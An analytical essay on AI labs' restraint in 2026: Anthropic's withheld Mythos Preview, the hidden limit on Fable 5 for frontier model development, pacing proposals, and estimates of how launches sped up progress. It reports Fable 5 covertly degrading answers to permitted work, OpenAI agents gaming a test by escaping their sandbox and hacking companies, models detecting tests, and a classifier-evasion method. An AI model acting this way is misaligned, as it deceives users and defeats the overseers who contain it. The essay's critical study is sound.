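Anthropic restricted two new models in the first half of 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding ways to break into software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, but limited the help it would give to people building frontier language models. Anthropic said it was worried about acceleration, which makes this limit the most explicit case of a lab restricting a product to avoid speeding up the field. The company at first chose not to tell users when the limit applied, but reversed that decision within two days.

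### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April. It was the company's first system card for a model it was not making generally available. The card is 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic held the model back mainly because of its skill at cybersecurity. In tests, it found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's own developers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill could help defenders find and fix flaws, but it could also help attackers break in. Anthropic therefore gave access to organisations that maintain important software and limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work. It later extended this programme, called Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according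 to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

This restraint was meant to prevent misuse, as with GPT-2, but the evidence of danger was much stronger. It did little to prevent acceleration. The card reported a "striking leap" in test scores over Anthropic's previous best model, so competitors learned what was possible even though they could not use Mythos Preview. The condition for a wider release also suggests that the concern was misuse. Anthropic held back Mythos-level models until its own safeguards were good enough, whereas it had held back the first Claude until another company launched a chatbot.

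Anthropic noted in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had rewritten in February, did not require any of this. The policy covered four kinds of catastrophic risk: two involving chemical and biological weapons, one involving sabotage by AI models and one involving automated research. It did not cover cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low. The company's most conspicuous act of restraint that year therefore came from a judgement its executives made outside the policy.

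The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. Anthropic gave up some revenue in that time, but not all of it, since it had priced Mythos Preview at more than twice what it later charged for Fable 5.

### How Anthropic thought it might speed up rivals

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with the new scaling policy in February, rated the risk from the company's models as low or very low in all four categories. It added in Section 6.1, "Acceleration dynamics", that even if Anthropic kept its own models safe, the company might be helping other developers build equally dangerous ones "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

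Anthropic described several ways this could happen. Other developers could train their own models on Claude's answers (distillation), which Anthropic's terms of service forbid. They could also obtain leaked secrets, or study Claude to work out how Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic's commercial success could draw investment into the field, and its large orders for computing power could lead suppliers to produce more.

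In a long footnote, Anthropic set out reasons for and against acceleration, and did not say that it was harmful overall. Faster progress leaves researchers less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. It also leaves developers less time to practise their safeguards, and the rest of the world less time to adapt and pass laws. On the other hand, faster progress might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might also make developers more likely to build very advanced AI with training methods like today's, which Anthropic thought less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And very advanced AI might arrive before computing hardware became plentiful enough to speed up progress further.

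Anthropic called these dynamics "meaningful caveats" to its findings of low risk and said they were hard to quantify. It still concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. The only remedy it proposed in the section was more work to prevent distillation.

Anthropic was more candid in this section than in its 2023 statement, where it said it did not want to speed up progress. By 2026 it said it might be doing so. But it did not estimate how large the effect was or say how large it would have to be before the company delayed a model.

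### The hidden limit in Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had the same weights, but classifiers screened requests to it. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that the safeguards were robust enough for general release. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on any request, and had not found one, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

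The post listed three areas the classifiers would cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one was triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Anthropic would tell the user.

The post left out a fourth area. Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card described "safeguards related to frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), written the day after the launch, reproduces the original text. Anthropic's three examples of such development were building the systems that prepare and run pretraining, building the infrastructure that spreads training across many computers, and designing machine learning chips.

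Anthropic wrote that recent models could speed up their own development, and referred readers to section 6.1 of the Risk Report for its worries about this. It added that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that technical limits would hold back "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively. Anthropic said it might alter the user's prompt, fine-tune a small part of the model, or use steering vectors, which push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction by adjusting the numbers it computes as it works. The user would not see any of these changes.

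The company estimated that the limit would affect about three in every ten thousand requests, mostly from fewer than one in a thousand organisations. These figures suggest a narrow measure, but with so few requests flagged, even a small error rate would matter. If the classifiers flagged one innocent request in every ten thousand, a third of flagged requests would be innocent. Under the original design, the people who made those requests would not have known that they had been flagged.

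The limit also fits poorly with the Risk Report that Anthropic cited to justify it. Section 6.1 was about rivals copying Claude, learning its secrets or benefiting from investment that Anthropic had attracted. It did not mention customers using Claude as a research assistant, which is what the limit restricted. Anthropic also advertised Fable 5 as the best model on nearly every benchmark it had tested. By the report's reasoning, a successful launch could bring more money into the field and speed up Anthropic's competitors, which a limit on a few requests in ten thousand would not prevent.

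A lab whose main worry was acceleration would have had more reason to delay Fable 5 than to weaken it for a small group of engineers. But a delay would have meant giving up far more revenue, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### The objections

Most critics were angriest about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, whose work on RLHF was cited earlier, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its rights to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, and that these were consistent with its beliefs. He thought the hidden limit caused the damage. In a post of 10 June, the programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research (Willison, 2026).

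A hidden limit does harm beyond the requests it affects. An engineer who gets a poor answer from Fable 5 can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic weakened it on purpose, so everyone who works near the limit has reason to distrust the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic had improved its earlier classifiers partly because users complained about wrongly blocked requests, but users can't complain about a block they don't know about. Anthropic could also have widened the limit over time without outsiders noticing.

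Safety researchers complained about the limit because many of them train models or study their internal workings, and they rely on AI tools to write code. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that when its author asked friends in the field whether the limit would apply to their projects, almost none could say, and they were reluctant to use Fable 5 as a result. If Fable 5 did make research faster, the limit would have slowed safety work as well as the work it was meant to slow.

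Other critics thought that Anthropic was mainly protecting its business. According to Goldman, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the episode greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Section 1.5 gives this view some support, because Anthropic defended the limit partly by citing a contract that bans competition. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, accepts that the motive was probably a mix of competition and safety, but considers both legitimate reasons for refusing to help rivals build frontier models. It calls only the hidden part a serious mistake.

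Jeremy Howard, who had reported academics' reactions to GPT-2 in 2019, made probably the most serious objection to the limit itself. Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while withholding that help from everyone else, so Howard argued that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, also thought that concentrating these abilities in a few hands was bad for humanity.

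Howard's objection applies even if Anthropic was sincere. A limit that binds only competitors can reduce the number of developers at the frontier and may slow those who are behind, but it can't slow the leader. Anthropic could reply that it had better safeguards than its rivals, so a wider lead for Anthropic would make the world safer. To accept that, outsiders would have to trust the company's own opinion of itself, and the hidden limit had just made that harder.

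### Anthropic's defence and its reversal

Anthropic gave up the secrecy almost at once. On 10 June it apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In a fuller statement, quoted in Willison (2026), it said it had chosen an invisible safeguard because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and with few wrongly flagged requests. It explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard by seeing which requests it blocks, so a visible one has to be very robust and takes time to build, while an invisible one can be narrower.

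The argument about probing is sound. The UK AI Security Institute had recently published a method that finds ways around Anthropic's classifiers by repeatedly revising a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. This method would work much less well if attackers could not tell when they had triggered a safeguard. But the same argument applies to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where getting past the safeguards could do far more damage, and Anthropic had chosen to tell users when they triggered those safeguards.

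The explanation also shows that the company was willing to hide from its customers a measure against acceleration so that it could launch its most powerful public model sooner.

Anthropic revised its *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 11 June. The card records the change at the beginning, and a new section describes how the safeguard works in each product (Anthropic, 2026).

| Section 1.5 | Original version, 9 June | Revised version, 11 June |
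|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Frontier LLM development, such as pretraining systems, training infrastructure and chip design | The same, with the same examples |
| What happens to a request | Fable 5 answers less effectively | Opus 4.8 answers in Anthropic's apps; the programming interface blocks the request unless the developer has set up a substitute |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or why the request was blocked |
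| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No figure, but "the vast majority of AI development or research" should be unaffected |
| Stated reasons | Acceleration, the terms of service, and models' ability to speed up their own development | Acceleration and the terms of service |

Anthropic also deleted a footnote about how the hidden safeguard affected the model's alignment, from a section on the risk of Claude undermining research at other AI companies. Anthropic had treated this behavior as a risk to assess when the model did it unprompted, and then designed a product to do something similar on purpose.

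The revision answered the objection about secrecy but not the others. It probably also made more people run into the limit, because Anthropic warned that visible classifiers would flag more innocent requests. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported that Opus 4.8 had taken over while he was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The classifiers also hindered independent testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that flagged questions sent through the API returned no answer, and that testers using the coding tool Claude Code had to search separate logs to find out which model had replied.

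Willison welcomed the end of the hidden limit but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

### Whether the limit still applies

The limit remained in place after the controversy. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, mentions the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but does not mention model development. However, a help page in use in October, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, confirms that the limit applied to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic had slightly changed the list of examples, removing pretraining systems and adding work on kernels (low-level programs that make calculations run efficiently) for "certain non-standard chips".

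Anthropic's developer documentation still included the limit in late November. *Refusals and fallback* lists "frontier_llm" as a category of refused request and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. Anthropic charges customers for refusals in this category, even when the model produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass the safeguards. It justifies the charge by saying that, as of September, it had measured few wrongly flagged requests in the category. The page names Fable 5 and 5.1 but not the newer Fable 5.2, so it is unclear from the page whether the limit covers that model.

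Anthropic's stated reason for the limit has changed more than the limit itself. In the June system card, it put acceleration first and the terms of service second. In the November documentation, it explains the category by citing its commercial terms, which restrict the development of competing models, and does not mention acceleration. This is weak evidence that its motive changed, since a technical manual would naturally tell customers which rule they have broken. Still, a developer who runs into the limit today would learn only the commercial reason.

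Mythos 5.2, like its predecessors, is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The public can use the same underlying model, with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2. Anthropic has therefore moved from withholding a whole model to withholding particular skills, which costs it much less revenue.

In June, the US government temporarily imposed a stricter limit than any Anthropic had chosen. The Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and restored it after the government lifted the controls. The episode shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market at short notice, but it is not evidence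 of the company's motives because the restraint was not voluntary.

### The move towards joint restraint

By the time Fable 5 launched, Anthropic was already arguing that the whole industry might need to slow down. On 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much its models were speeding up its research. The company warned that AI systems might soon be able to design and build their successors with little human input, which could increase the risk of people losing control of them.

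Some coverage, such as Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the report as a call for an industry-wide pause, made just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In the passage that Scientific American quoted, Anthropic argued more cautiously that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, so that society and safety research could keep up. Anthropic launched a state-of-the-art model five days later. This was consistent with asking for the option, because Anthropic had promised nothing about what it would do until the option existed.

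Support for joint restraint grew after an accident at OpenAI. On 21 July the company disclosed that its AI agents, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

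A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By early August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

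OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would have to control its pace. The company said it hoped to help the government, other labs and the open-source community develop ways to do so.

The signatories were asking for something no lab could supply by itself, because an agreement to slow down needs a way to check what each developer is training and a penalty for cheating. The letter did not commit anyone to slow down, so companies gave up very little by signing it. But the demand was sensible, since tools for verifying an agreement would take time to build and could arrive too late to be useful.

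### The November proposals

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out the law he wanted. Frontier labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. A lab that built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The government would be able to block training runs it considered dangerous, but Amodei did not want a general pause.

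The waiting period would restrict what a lab does with a model in private, unlike every earlier case of restraint described here. This would be a large change from how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview. The company gave its staff an early version on 24 February after a 24-hour review, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. Under Amodei's proposal, if Mythos Preview had counted as a much stronger model, Anthropic could not have used it for research on the next model until late April or late May.

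The rule would also partly answer Howard's criticism. The limit in Fable 5 restrained only Anthropic's rivals, but a waiting period would bind whichever lab was ahead, including Anthropic.

How much the rule would slow progress depends on what the lab could do in the meantime. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster and the lab must wait 90 days to use it. If the lab can keep working with its older models, it spends those 90 days on work that would have taken 75 with the new model, so the rule delays it by 15 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 45 days. The rule would matter most when AI was speeding up research dramatically, which is when Amodei most wants more time.

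OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

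Such limits need a measure of capability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity. It reflects how well a model predicts text. For a passage of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower one. The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it cheaply, and because it has fallen steadily as they have used more computing power in pretraining.

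Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

The history of feedback training supports his argument. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to GPT-3, but the small model would almost certainly have had the higher perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity would have treated GPT-3 as more advanced. Labs under such a limit could stop improving their pretraining and spend their money on feedback training and other reinforcement learning, where most of their progress would not show up in perplexity.

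### Regulatory capture and collusion

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Outside testing and resident evaluators would burden a start-up more than Anthropic, which raised about $81 billion when it went public that month. The Fable 5 episode also gave reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had just used worries about acceleration to justify a limit that protected its own lead.

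On the other hand, the plan targeted frontier labs, and the waiting period would fall hardest on the lab with the strongest model. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose a rule that made it wait. Much would depend on how the law defined a frontier lab and a "much stronger" model, and on whether it applied to competitors abroad.

On 18 September, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually harm customers. Publicly endorsing the same idea is not the same as making an agreement, but a specific deal to delay models or cap their abilities would look much more like an illegal one.

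The legal risk is greater for OpenAI's proposal than for Amodei's, because labs that agreed on limits among themselves would be coordinating with competitors rather than obeying a law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to publish guidance on what labs may discuss.

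## Whether restraint changed the pace of the field

Any estimate of what restraint achieved depends on a guess about what would have happened without it, for example if Claude had been on sale by September 2022. There is a fair amount of evidence to inform that guess. In 2023 two people who knew the field well argued about how much ChatGPT had sped it up, and their final estimates were only a few months apart. The dates when rivals matched secretive labs' models are known. In 2026 an outside group measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models, including some it had not released.

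### What ChatGPT's launch was worth in weeks

The 2023 argument took place in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano's defence of his work at OpenAI. His main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

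Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, let alone to investment in the company. He also objected that if people gave every product, company and executive decision this much credit, the total would be many times the actual investment. He asked Habryka how much AI investment there was in total.

Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total varied by about half depending on the year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT would be 8% to 20% of that. This share seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years.

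The total was therefore Habryka's figure, and Christiano only did the division. Ten billion dollars is 2% of $500 billion and 5% of $200 billion. Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he said he was probably happy to agree. He also withdrew part of his objection, because the variances of independent causes add up, rather than their sizes. If investment typically differs from its average by $100 billion, its variance is $100^2$, or 10,000. A cause that moves it by $10 billion contributes $10^2$, or 100, so it would take a hundred such causes to produce the full variance.

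Christiano then guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

A simple formula reproduces the part of this that concerns money:

$$\Delta t \approx \varepsilon \cdot \frac{w \, \Delta I}{I} \cdot 52 \text{ weeks}$$

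Here $\Delta I$ is the extra investment in one year and $I$ is the total. The weight $w$ is how much more an extra dollar contributes to frontier progress than an average dollar of AI spending. The factor $\varepsilon$ is 1 if progress rises in proportion to investment, and lower if returns diminish. An extra 5% for a year would then advance progress by at most 2.6 weeks. Christiano's "less than a week" implies that $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.4, which is plausible, since a lab can't hire good researchers as quickly as it can raise money.

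Habryka replied that the $10 billion would do more harm than other AI spending because companies would aim much more of it directly at general intelligence. He guessed that it should count three to five times as much.

| Extra investment | Weighted share of the total | Weeks if progress rises in proportion | Weeks if $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion out of $500 billion, unweighted | 2% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
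| $10 billion out of $200 billion, unweighted | 5% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| $10 billion out of $500 billion, counted three times | 6% | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| $10 billion out of $200 billion, counted five times | 25% | 13 | 5.2 |

Habryka's answer was 8 to 16 weeks. The weight alone produces that figure only if the total is small and returns barely diminish. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and he expected the extra spending to attract more. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, so the weight accounts for most of the disagreement.

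After reading that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in January 2023, Habryka raised his $10 billion figure by half, to $15 billion, which would be 3% to 7.5% of his totals. But the user count was a doubtful estimate from web-traffic data, the same one Simon Willison had distrusted, so it was a poor reason to change the figure.

The two men disagreed more about the cause. Christiano thought ChatGPT had mattered because it showed people that they had underestimated language models, which GPT-4 would have done anyway. He believed a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had nearly the same effect. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft put into Bing in February 2023, as an example of what companies get without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney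 kept repeating itself and even older models trained without RLHF did not. Both sides were guessing how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example is weak evidence for either view.

If Christiano is right, keeping the RLHF papers secret would have achieved very little, and withholding ChatGPT would have delayed broad public awareness of AI by about fifteen weeks, until GPT-4 came out. In a footnote he added much later, he guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

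### The guesses against later spending

Habryka's total for 2023 now looks too high. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment that year, much of it on Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Another participant in the discussion had suspected the total was too high, and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies together. He calculated that a large technology company investing $50 billion in AI would need about 55,000 people working on it, when such companies had 100,000 to 200,000 employees in all.

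ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 20% of a $50 billion total. The formula above then gives about ten weeks if progress rises in proportion and about four if it doesn't. Correcting the total therefore moves the answer towards Habryka's, because a smaller total has the same effect as a larger weight. Applying both in full would be double counting.

The four companies had also spent roughly $150 billion in 2022. ChatGPT seems at first to have led them to redirect money towards AI. The large increase came afterwards, and by 2025 they were spending around $400 billion a year.

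An increase of $250 billion suggests that a guess of $10 billion was too low, but most of the increase can't be credited to one launch. Better models came out every few months, and customers paid for them. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Companies with sales growing that fast would have attracted investment however the public first heard of chatbots.

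During the argument, Christiano suggested it would be better to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and how far. Spending that rises from $150 billion to $400 billion in two years grows by about 4% a month. At that rate, companies that invest 2% to 5% more than they otherwise would are two to five weeks ahead of schedule. This is close to Christiano's estimate for the launch as a whole. This check is rough because ChatGPT may have caused some of the growth, and AI spending probably grew faster than the companies' total spending.

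### An upper bound for the Claude delay

The same reasoning limits how long Anthropic could have delayed the race by holding back Claude in 2022. The delay was at most the time between Claude's earliest possible launch and ChatGPT's launch on 30 November, because the race was under way after that. The earliest possible launch depends on which account of Claude's training is right and on how long Anthropic needed to turn a model into a product. Anthropic launched Claude about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT removed its reason for waiting, so fifteen weeks is a fair guess for the preparation.

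| Assumption | Earliest launch in 2022 | Lead over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had a model in spring (say, 1 May) and could have launched it at once | 1 May | 30 weeks |
| It had the model on 1 May but needed fifteen weeks to prepare | 13 August | 16 weeks |
| It finished the model at the end of August and could have launched it at once | 1 September | 13 weeks |
| It finished at the end of August and needed fifteen weeks | 13 December | None |

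Anthropic can therefore claim to have gained the world at most thirty weeks, and that figure assumes that a startup of about 50 people would have launched its first product on the day it finished training. Thirteen to sixteen weeks is more realistic, and fits Amodei's statement that the world gained "a few months". If Anthropic was as far from having a product as the fifteen weeks suggest, and Perrigo's date for the model is right, holding the model back gained no time.

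These limits apply to when the race started. The effect on when the field reaches a given level of capability is smaller, since work was already under way and the race only sped it up. Christiano credited ChatGPT with speeding up the field by one to four weeks, and it came out fifteen weeks before GPT-4. At the same rate, a thirteen-week delay to the race would set the field back by about one to three and a half weeks, and a thirty-week delay by two to eight. Habryka's figures would give seven to fourteen weeks for the thirteen-week delay. The top of that range is longer than the delay itself, which makes sense only if the start of the race also changed how companies behaved later.

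The true effect could easily be smaller, because releasing Claude in September 2022 might not have started a race. ChatGPT succeeded as a free public web page, whereas Anthropic first offered Claude mainly to businesses and did not open its own public chat page until July 2023. A similar launch in September 2022 would probably have impressed software developers, but few other people would have noticed it. Google's executives might still have reacted, but OpenAI had sold text-davinci-003 and its predecessors without alarming them.

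Anthropic's secrecy about Claude may even have sped up the field, since some reporting suggests that rumours about the unreleased model helped push OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner. Anthropic also kept using Claude internally. It said this was for safety research, but a good assistant also helps its developers with other work.

### How quickly rivals caught up

Replication lags are easier to measure, because the dates are public.

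| Original | What its developer withheld | Who matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Full weights, training code and data | Two graduate students and their colleagues, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights and training code | DeepMind's Gopher, finished in December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights and training code | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 months |
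| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | Weights, method and the model's full reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

GPT-3 appears twice because the lag depends on which developer is measured. Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3-like models in 2022 and found that two years passed before a group that had set out to replicate GPT-3, at Meta, succeeded and published its work. But DeepMind had built a larger model within seven months and did not disclose it for another year. Counting only published models in 2021 would therefore have made OpenAI's lead over DeepMind look much longer than it was.

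Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for most groups was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. OpenAI's secrecy added to these obstacles, but it had described GPT-3's design and size in a long paper, and a company with enough money and engineers could work from that. The two-year lag was therefore mostly due to how expensive GPT-3 was.

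The o1 case is a better test of secrecy because OpenAI disclosed far less. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI reported that it had trained this behaviour with large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more time to think, but it did not explain the method. It also showed users only a summary of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason, since a rival could have trained a model on the full text.

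DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1's weights and a detailed paper 130 days after o1-preview came out. R1 roughly equalled the finished version of o1 on mathematics and programming tests. The training method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave its base model problems whose answers a program could check, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and a required format. A version trained only this way, with no examples of good reasoning to imitate, went from solving 16% of the problems on a hard mathematics contest to 71%. To make R1 pleasant to use, DeepSeek added imitation training and a round of ordinary feedback training.

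Secrecy accounts for only part of OpenAI's four-month lead, because rivals would have needed some of that time even with full instructions. Six weeks after DeepSeek published everything about R1, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a much smaller model that it said performed about as well. If a capable competitor needs roughly six weeks when nothing is hidden, OpenAI's secrecy added about twelve. That estimate may be too high, because Alibaba had been working on reasoning models since at least the previous autumn and might have needed more than six weeks without that work. It may also be too low, because DeepSeek had relevant work behind it by September and might otherwise have taken longer than four months.

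In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. In November 2024, Nathan Lambert and his colleagues described a similar way of training on checkable answers in their work on Tülu 3. So at least two groups outside OpenAI were close to the method before R1 was released. By announcing o1, OpenAI gave them perhaps the most valuable piece of information, that the method would work on a large scale.

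Hiding a model's reasoning probably did obstruct copying. Anthropic has since tested this directly, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company summarises its models' reasoning before showing it to users, and a small model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrases Claude's remarks between tool uses if they are between 50 and 500 tokens long. To measure the effect of these defences, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts of Claude's work, as someone copying Claude would. The copies gained clearly less on coding and cybersecurity tests when the transcripts had been through the defences. Results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people trying to get round them.

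Secrecy works better against rivals who want to copy a model's outputs than against rivals who can find the method themselves. A company like DeepSeek can either copy outputs or find the method, which limits what a lab gains by blocking only one.

By late 2026 the best models with public weights were still only months behind the best closed models on the market. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI had estimated the average gap at about three months. But both comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic's staff were using an early Mythos Preview fifteen weeks before the public got a model of that class, so a rival that matches Fable 5 four months after its launch is more than seven months behind Anthropic.

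### Whether delay only stores up a jump

Christiano's strongest argument against withholding RLHF was that doing so would have created an overhang. People would have kept underestimating language models, and investment would have grown more slowly, until someone showed what the models could do. Expectations and investment would then have caught up quickly. He thought this catch-up would have cancelled most of the benefit of the delay.

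He made the same argument about money. If the first dangerous systems cost $10 billion to train, a developer that wants to spend $100 billion can scale up only tenfold. If they cost $1 billion because companies have been slow to invest, it can scale up a hundredfold, perhaps within a couple of years. He therefore preferred that companies already be spending heavily when dangerous systems arrived.

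ChatGPT's launch fits this picture fairly well, since it suddenly showed the public capabilities that had been on sale for months. Without it, the public would have gone from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in one step the following March. On this view, OpenAI's hurried launch was slightly beneficial because it split a large surprise into two smaller ones.

The reply to the overhang argument is that a delay still slows the field even if later catch-up erases most of it. If a lab delays the race by thirteen weeks and catch-up erases 80% of that, the field is still 2.6 weeks later than it would have been. Overhang makes restraint a mistake only if catch-up erases the whole delay, or if the weeks lost at the end were worth more than the weeks gained at the beginning.

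Christiano thought the later weeks were worth more. He expected the great majority of useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, because those systems would display the problems that matter. Suppose a delay adds thirteen weeks now and removes ten later, and that a later week is worth three times as much to safety researchers. The delay then gains 13 units of useful work and loses 30, even though powerful AI arrives three weeks later. In the footnote to his post, he likewise wrote that not much work per week was going into reducing the risk in 2018, so losing a week of it did little harm.

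Christiano's argument was good in 2018 and reasonable in 2022, but it weakens every year because it depends on the valuable time being in the future. Researchers in 2026 have models that hack into companies and can often detect when they are being tested. If these are the systems Christiano was waiting for, a week of delay is valuable now, and his reasoning favours restraint.

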